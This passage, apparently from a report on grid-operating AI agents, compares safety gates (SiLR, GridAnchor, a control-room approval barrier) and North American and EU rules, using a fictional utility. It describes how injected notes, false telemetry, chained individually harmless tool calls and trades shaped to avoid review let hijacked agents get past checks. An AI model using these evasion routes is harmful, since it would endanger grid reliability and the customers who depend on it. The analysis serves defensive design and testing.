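In another experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. Using it was optional in one version, while in the other the grid carried out only actions the tool had approved. The attacked cases included the misleading note.

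| Proposer | Used the tool when optional | Violations when optional | Violations when mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% of cases | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% of cases | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| A simple program that never checks | 0% of cases | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Making the checker mandatory did not reduce the agents' violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. The agents already used the checker almost every time, so nearly all the remaining violations were requests it had wrongly approved. Most of these requests involved wrong phase labels.

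The check should still be mandatory. The simple program caused 72 violations when it could skip the tool and none when it couldn't, although with the check required it exported no extra power because it never asked for approval. A utility can't be sure that its agent will always behave like Sonnet. The earlier note led two models to approve unsafe requests, and a real attacker could try many more notes. The requirement also has little downside, since it reduced the agents' safe exports by only 2 to 5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

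### Recovering a grid that is already in trouble

A gate that approves a command only if it leaves the grid fully safe can block an agent from fixing an emergency. Suppose two lines are overloaded and relieving each one takes a separate command. Whichever command the agent sends first would leave the other line overloaded, so the gate rejects it and the agent can't relieve either line.

An agent may still fail to find a safe way to do its task when its dangerous actions are blocked. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes research in which checks intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

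*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for grids that are already outside their limits. The gate tries each command on a simulated copy of the grid and accepts it if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. In 21 simulated emergencies that each needed several actions, an agent using this gate recovered the grid every time, but it never did so with a gate that required a fully safe result at each step.

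Zhou and colleagues also tried accepting any command that didn't noticeably increase the total overload. The best version recovered 9 times out of 21. The total can fall even when the overload on one line grows. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and a command changes this to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1, but one line is nearly twice as overloaded as before. In 120 attacks designed to concentrate overloads in this way, the gate based on the total accepted 43 harmful commands. A gate that only prevented new overloads accepted 11, and SiLR accepted none.

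SiLR's gate does not depend on the language model being trustworthy. In tests, attackers could rewrite the agent's instructions and insert text into everything it read, and none of 60 such attacks left the grid worse off. But the attackers could not alter the simulator or its starting state. The guarantee assumes that the live grid will respond as the simulator predicts, so false telemetry or a wrong phase label could defeat this gate too.

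### Repairing actions and controlling permissions

Some gates replace a dangerous command instead of refusing it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes one for a learned controller. If the simulation predicts an overload, the gate searches a short list of corrective actions for the safe one that changes the fewest controls. This keeps the grid running without waiting for a person, but a gate given false data could choose a harmful correction.

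GridAnchor, Bahi and Masrur's verification software for a chain of forecasting, estimation and dispatch programs, also repairs actions. It compares each program's output with meter readings and a model of the feeder. When an output doesn't match, GridAnchor replaces the suspicious values, reruns the later programs and, if necessary, finds the closest action that keeps voltages within limits.

Over 16 simulated days, GridAnchor prevented every voltage violation while curtailing 8.9% more renewable energy than an ideal controller that knew the grid's true state. Several simpler detectors performed nearly as well when Bahi and Masrur gave them the same repair method, so the repair method may matter more than the detector's sophistication. A filter that adjusted every action without looking for errors also prevented all violations but curtailed 50.0 megawatt-hours, compared with GridAnchor's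 32.7. GridAnchor depends on genuine meter readings, and the tests did not include an attacker who falsified them.

Mylonas and colleagues built a control-room barrier that controls permissions. When the language model proposes an action that needs approval, the barrier issues a token and waits for the operator to use it to approve the action. The token works once, only for that user, tool and set of values, and expires after five minutes by default, so an attacker can't reuse an old approval or attach it to a different request.

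This barrier doesn't predict what a command would do to the grid. The tools that need approval run forecasts and outage simulations, so the perfect record in the tests is weak evidence about real switching commands. The barrier also doesn't ensure that the model uses the right data or settings. In 11 of 310 ordinary runs, it used the wrong ones, such as solar output when the operator had asked about wind. The answers gave genuine numbers and named their source, but an operator in a hurry could overlook the mistake.

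| Design | What it trusts | What it tests | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinGridShield | The estimated state, the network model and line ratings | Line flows, generator limits, connections and cuts in demand after one command | Voltages, and any test with falsified data |
| Xia's gate | Smart meters, phase records and the twin's predicted rise | Voltage near the solar systems making the request | Line overloads; it also misses many wrong phase labels |
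| SiLR | The simulator and its starting state | Whether a command creates or worsens a violation | False data about the starting state |
| GridAnchor | Meter readings and recent records of normal operation | Whether programs' outputs fit the readings and each other | Falsified meters; it also misses most old but consistent messages |
| Control-room barrier | The operator, the data and the approved tools | Permissions, approvals and the source of each number | The physical effect of a command |

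A utility could combine these designs, using the control-room barrier to limit which commands an agent may propose, a network twin to predict their results, and Xia's re-check for requests near a voltage limit. All of them would still depend on accurate network records.

### Harm that builds up over several actions

A series of commands can cause harm even if each one passes its check. Suppose Tarn Valley's agent sends commands to discharge 10 megawatt-hours from a 60-megawatt-hour battery in each of six afternoon hours. The grid stays within its limits every time, but the battery is empty before the evening peak. SiLR's rule has a similar gap because it lets an overload grow by 5% at each step, so eight accepted steps could make the overload almost 50% worse.

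For this reason, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) argues that checks should cover the whole course of an agent's work. In its example, an agent in a mobile phone network gradually takes capacity away from the emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but together the changes prevent the service from recovering in the required time.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) studies software that checks several actions together against rules, such as a minimum time between two operations of the same equipment. It notes that STAC, a set of attacks built from individually harmless tool calls, succeeds more than 90% of the time. A rule could require the battery to have 40 megawatt-hours left at 5 p.m., but someone has to think of each such rule in advance.

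Simultaneous requests create a related problem. If a line has room for 30 megawatts and two agents each ask to add 20, a gate that checks both requests against the same starting state will approve both. The gate needs to reserve capacity for the first request before it checks the second.

### Changes too fast for a steady-state model

The twins in these tests predict where the grid will settle after a command, but not what happens on the way. Suppose a hijacked agent stops a 3,000-megawatt battery fleet from discharging. In a steady-state model, another plant may replace the power immediately, leaving every line within its limits. But on the 60,000-megawatt grid described earlier, if reserves didn't respond, the frequency could fall in about two seconds to the level at which relays disconnect customers. A cap on how much power an agent may change per minute would address this case without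 a more complicated twin.

Other fast problems are harder to prevent with a simple limit. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) studies the seconds after a fault, when power swings can overload other equipment, such as transformers. It says that recent large disturbances involved fast interactions that static screening missed. A command could therefore pass a steady-state N-1 check and still leave the grid vulnerable to the next fault.

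Engineers have software that simulates these events, but few agents use it. *AgentiGrid* (2026) reviewed existing grid agents and found that only PowerAgent reported dynamic simulations. It argues that grid agents should cover the stability of voltage, frequency and generators' rotation. A gate would need to cover all three, and its simulations would have to finish before the decision was due.

### Trades need a different check

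A gate that predicts power flows can't determine whether a bid is sensible. In the earlier example, a false forecast led Tarn Valley to buy 120 megawatts when it needed 90, and the utility lost $4,800 an hour. A network twin would have shown no problem, because the market's dispatch program kept the line within its limit.

A gate for trades has to account for the company's other commitments. *Functional Architecture of European Electricity Trading Markets* (2026) explains that whether a day-ahead bid is workable depends on the company's existing long-term contracts, how much it can correct later in the day, and its exposure to imbalance charges. The paper proposes a system that submits nothing if a bid breaks any rule. This is usually safer than submitting a bad bid, but a utility that misses the day-ahead auction may have to buy all its power at the real-time price, so it should have a simple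 standby bid ready.

*SolarChain-Eval* (2026) tests using a language model to review trading agents trained by trial and error. The review happens only when there are warning signs, such as a supply shortage or a trade that moves the price too far. Other software checks the format and numbers of the model's answer. Reviewing only suspicious trades saves time, but an attacker could try to make trades that don't trigger a review.

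A trading gate can also fail by relying on the same evidence as the agent it checks. If it judges Tarn Valley's bid against the same false forecast of 120 megawatts, the purchase will look correct. The gate needs other evidence, such as recent metered demand or an independent forecast.

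## Binding rules, testing and their gaps

Most of the defences described so far are optional, because official guidance on AI agents is voluntary. The binding rules mostly concern cybersecurity in general. How strictly they apply to an agent depends on which equipment it can reach and who owns that equipment.

### How North America sorts grid equipment

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them enforceable in the United States. The cybersecurity standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP). ReliabilityFirst is one of NERC's six regional bodies. Its *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025) describes the CIP standards as a minimum framework and the only "mandatory and enforceable" cybersecurity standards. Fines can exceed $1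 million a day for each violation.

CIP covers the bulk electric system, which broadly means equipment connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Most solar, wind and battery plants count as part of that system if they total more than 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 megawatts) at one such connection, according to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an analysis by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber.

Under a second test, set by NERC's definition, a device is covered if its failure or misuse could harm the bulk system within 15 minutes. FERC's (2026) order on the latest version of the rating standard explains that the owner then rates its systems as low, medium or high impact, according to the harm that losing or misusing them could do. The control centres that run large areas of the grid are high impact. A control centre that operates at least 1,500 megawatts of generation is at least medium, and most other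 systems are low.

Tarn Valley, the fictional utility, might have ten 100-megawatt solar parks, each connected at 115 kilovolts. Each park would be part of the bulk system, but the control centre would rate as low impact because it commands only 1,000 megawatts. An agent that curtails the parks directly could affect the grid within minutes, so it would fall under CIP. An agent that drafts tomorrow's bids probably would not, even though an accepted bid becomes a dispatch instruction the next day. If Tarn Valley bought five more parks, its control centre would command 1,500 megawatts, and the curtailing agent would face much stricter rules without any change to its software.

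### What the stricter ratings require

For medium- and high-impact systems, CIP-004 requires a utility to authorize each person's access, review it regularly and revoke it when the person leaves. The standard is written for human users, with requirements for training and a criminal background check that make no sense for an AI agent. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* therefore suggests that utilities ask who has authorized each non-human user and where an agent can inherit an employee's permissions.

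CIP-010, which covers change control, requires a utility to record a baseline for each system, including its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches, and to authorize any change to it. Ampyx Cyber points out that the vendor of a hosted model can update it without changing anything in the baseline, so the agent may start behaving differently without any change in the utility's records.

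Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* lists changes that should reopen an earlier approval, including new permissions, newly connected data, a different model version and the removal of a human approval step. Removing an approval step is easy to miss because it can leave the installed software unchanged. If somebody at Tarn Valley switched off the operator's approval for curtailments, the agent would go from recommending curtailments to carrying them out.

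CIP-013 requires each utility to have a plan for managing risks from suppliers, including how vendors disclose vulnerabilities and how the utility verifies that software is genuine. FERC considers these rules incomplete. Davis Wright Tremaine's *September FERC Orders Reshape Bulk Power System Reliability* (2025) reports that FERC gave NERC 18 months from September 2025 to close the gaps, so new or revised standards are due in March 2027.

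Owners of low-impact systems mostly follow a single, shorter standard, CIP-003. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) describes a version that added controls on vendors' remote access, and Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026* gives its effective date as 1 April 2026. A later version, which FERC (2026) approved in March, will also require owners to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. These controls make a stolen vendor login harder to use, but they would not stop an agent with a valid login from following an instruction in a work order. Tarn Valley would also not have to keep a CIP-010 baseline for its agent.

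### How much equipment escapes

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) finds that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing now lies outside the medium and high ratings, which carry stricter rules. Those rules cover a smaller share of grid equipment than they did ten years ago, and the share is still shrinking as small plants multiply. NERC worries that attackers could combine many small compromises into a large disturbance.

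According to NERC, DER aggregators, large electricity users and car-charging equipment have no enforceable CIP protection. The 3,000-megawatt battery fleet in the earlier example could trigger load shedding. If it consisted of home batteries, its operator might still have no CIP duties, while the owner of a single 100-megawatt solar park would have some.

CIP-012 leaves a similar gap in communications. It protects data sent between control centres but not readings sent to them from a substation or power plant. These readings often cross telephone companies' networks unencrypted, in protocols that may not detect altered or replayed messages. An attacker inside the telephone network could therefore falsify the readings without breaking into a substation.

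The roadmap recommends closing this gap and requiring multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) for remote access to low-impact systems. In a July presentation, Texas RE (2026), another of NERC's regional bodies, still listed the authentication rule as a proposal for a drafting project. NERC bases its risk scores on professional judgement and an industry survey, so they are better for sorting risks into broad groups than for ranking them precisely.

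A utility can't easily show auditors how a cloud company configures its machines, which discourages it from running medium- and high-impact systems in the cloud. NERC has a project on standards for third-party cloud services and wants to raise the project's priority from medium to high. Smaller companies have fewer obligations, so they have more freedom to put an agent in the cloud.

FERC's audits found that companies can also underrate systems that fall under the rules. According to Ampyx Cyber, auditors in 2026 found two cases where a parent company or contractor controlled generation for several owners from one control centre. Together the plants met the medium-impact criteria, but each owner had rated its own systems as low. FERC did not blame AI, but a vendor whose agent ran 500 megawatts for each of four utilities would control 2,000 megawatts, and each client might see only its own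 500. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) notes that FERC's auditors had advised owners a year earlier to count DERs when rating their control centres.

### What US regulators did about AI in 2026

The same audits looked at AI tools such as ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which FERC's staff report of 13 October calls "super intelligence" tools. Auditors found them increasingly embedded in networks that fall under CIP, generally with controls, though utilities managed the tools' access differently. The report applies the existing access rules in CIP-004 and creates no new standard. It covers several companies, too few to show how common such tools are.

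FERC and NERC have moved faster on AI as a consumer of electricity. In July, FERC ordered mandatory standards for "computational loads" such as data centres, whose size and sensitivity to voltage and frequency can disturb the grid (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*). By October, the draft covered sites of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts and above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). It still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. These standards would govern how a data centre draws power but would not limit what an agent running inside it may do to the grid.

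### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies any AI system intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply as high-risk. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, the preamble narrows this to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. It also excludes systems used only for cybersecurity.

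An agent that curtails a solar park to keep a line from overloading could well qualify, but one that chooses the price of tomorrow's solar power probably doesn't. Tarn Valley's redesign gave overload protection to a local controller that follows a fixed rule, and that controller would probably not count as AI under the Act. Moving the safety function out of the agent would therefore reduce both the physical risk and the legal burden.

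Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight, taking into account the danger that people trust the output too much. They must also protect the system against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. For electricity supply, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector. A utility that adapts a general-purpose model to a high-risk task can become the provider.

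None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category. Even then, an agent already in service will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to install agents early.

The NIS2 Directive, a general cybersecurity law, already applies through national legislation. It requires companies in critical sectors to manage risks, including those from suppliers, and to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. In electricity, it covers aggregators as well as producers and network operators. But it normally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and annual revenue or total assets of no more than €10 million, unless a government decides a particular company is too important to exempt.

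The third law, a 2024 network code on cybersecurity, concerns electricity flows between countries. Authorities use an index of the possible consequences of a cyberattack to identify "high-impact" and "critical-impact" companies. High-impact companies must apply minimum controls to their important processes, and critical-impact companies must also apply advanced ones. The index reflects the danger better than a count of staff, since a small company may control a lot of power. However, the code covers only processes that matter to cross-border flows, so an agent would not be covered merely because it could black out one neighbourhood.

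The table applies both regimes to Tarn Valley, assuming it has more than 50 staff, and to a fictional aggregator with 30 staff and annual revenue of €8 million.

| Agent | North American CIP standards | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn Valley's agent drafts tomorrow's bids from a cloud service | Probably outside, because an error would take hours to affect the grid | NIS2 applies to the utility; the AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't apply |
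| The agent curtails ten parks (1,000 MW) | Low impact: a security plan and controls on remote access | NIS2, and probably high-risk duties from December 2027 if curtailment protects a line |
| The agent curtails 15 parks (1,500 MW) | Medium impact: access approvals, change records and supplier checks | As for ten parks, with a stronger case for applying the network code |
| The aggregator's agent controls 300 MW of home batteries | Outside | Normally outside NIS2; high-risk duties depend on the agent's function, not the company's size |

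The aggregator has the fewest duties in both places, though its agent controls three times as much power as one of Tarn Valley's parks.

### Federal testbeds

Among these rules, only the AI Act's future requirements set a standard for how well an agent must resist manipulation. US national laboratories have begun building ways to measure this resistance, including Idaho National Laboratory's TAIGR programme and two testbeds at Lawrence Livermore.

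The first Livermore testbed is Mjölnir, which CESER (2026), the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, announced in April. Users upload a model that supports grid operations or planning and run adversarial tests on it. Mjölnir measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely or reveal private data, and how it performs during a failure or compromise. Because users can run the same tests on several models, a utility choosing between two demand-forecasting models could see which is harder to manipulate and by how much.

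Comparing models this way leaves out most of what makes an agent dangerous, such as its tools and instructions. The second testbed, Stormbreaker, addresses this with two methods, which CESER (2026) describes in its July announcement. "Configuration transfer" changes one or more parts of the system, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measures the effect. "Limit discovery" makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails.

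At Tarn Valley, a configuration test might run the same agent with and without the notes field in outage tickets to measure how much of the injection risk comes from the notes. A limit test might falsify readings from one meter, then two, and so on until the agent approved an unsafe increase in solar output.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three models, four sets of instructions, five sets of tools and ten grid conditions make 600 combinations. Changing one part at a time from a single baseline takes 19 tests but could miss a failure that occurs only when a particular model has a particular tool.

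CESER's announcements include no scores for either testbed. Utilities can ask about demonstrations of Stormbreaker, but a small company choosing an agent needs published results to compare.

### What a useful test needs

A useful test hides the grid's true condition from the agent. As in Xia's experiments, the tester should score the agent by what happens on the simulated grid, not by whether its action suited the readings it received.

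Tests need an attacker who adapts to the defense, because Xia's gate let through far more unsafe requests once the attacker knew how it worked. A fixed list of attacks also becomes less useful over time, because developers can train models to resist those attacks. To limit this, testers could publish scores but keep some of the scenarios secret.

The agent also needs the same authority during testing that it will have in service. If Tarn Valley tested a read-only version, it would learn nothing about harmful bids. The test should include the real tools and spending limits, as well as the people who approve actions, who should have their usual amount of time to decide.

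The tester should count the useful work the agent completes and the safe actions it rejects, as well as the harm prevented, because an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on harm alone. One run without failures is weak evidence, since it can't rule out a low failure rate and a determined attacker could attack more effectively than the test did. The tester should run a new test after any change on Ampyx Cyber's list.

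### Should rules for grid agents be mandatory?

The case for mandatory rules is strongest for small operators. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller utilities have adopted cloud services quickly, and probably AI too, partly because they face less regulation. Small utilities often can't persuade a supplier to change its product, so they may have to accept an agent without a spending limit, which a large utility might refuse to buy. A legal requirement would make the supplier include the limit for everyone. It would also protect customers who are harmed by an outage but have no say in which agent their utility buys.

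Stewart and colleagues nevertheless expect AI adoption to outpace standards and regulation, and call for other approaches. Virtualization, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual computers, supports their expectation. NERC asked FERC to approve standards for it in July 2024, and FERC approved them in March 2026. They take effect on 1 April 2028, almost four years after the request, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Anthropic released MCP four months after NERC's request, so a rule about agents' tools written at the time of the request would have predated the protocol many agents now use.

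Rules can also delay defences. NERC says cloud-based security services can help utilities detect attacks and recover faster, but the cloud standards project is unfinished. If each model update needed weeks of paperwork, a utility might keep running an older model that was easier to hijack.

These objections apply to rules that prescribe a technology, such as a particular text filter, but much less to limits on what an agent may do. A requirement that software outside the agent cap how many megawatts the agent can shift per minute would still make sense if the model changed every month. Requirements to authenticate remote users and record each command would too. None of these rules would need to mention AI, and they would also limit the damage from a stolen password or a faulty conventional program.

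Deciding who must comply is the harder problem. A threshold based on staff numbers would miss a 30-person aggregator, and one based on the plants each company owns would miss a contractor that controls plants for several owners. Regulators would do better to base the threshold on the total power that one control point can change, regardless of who owns the equipment. Operators that control only a few megawatts could remain exempt, because the effects of their errors would be mostly local.
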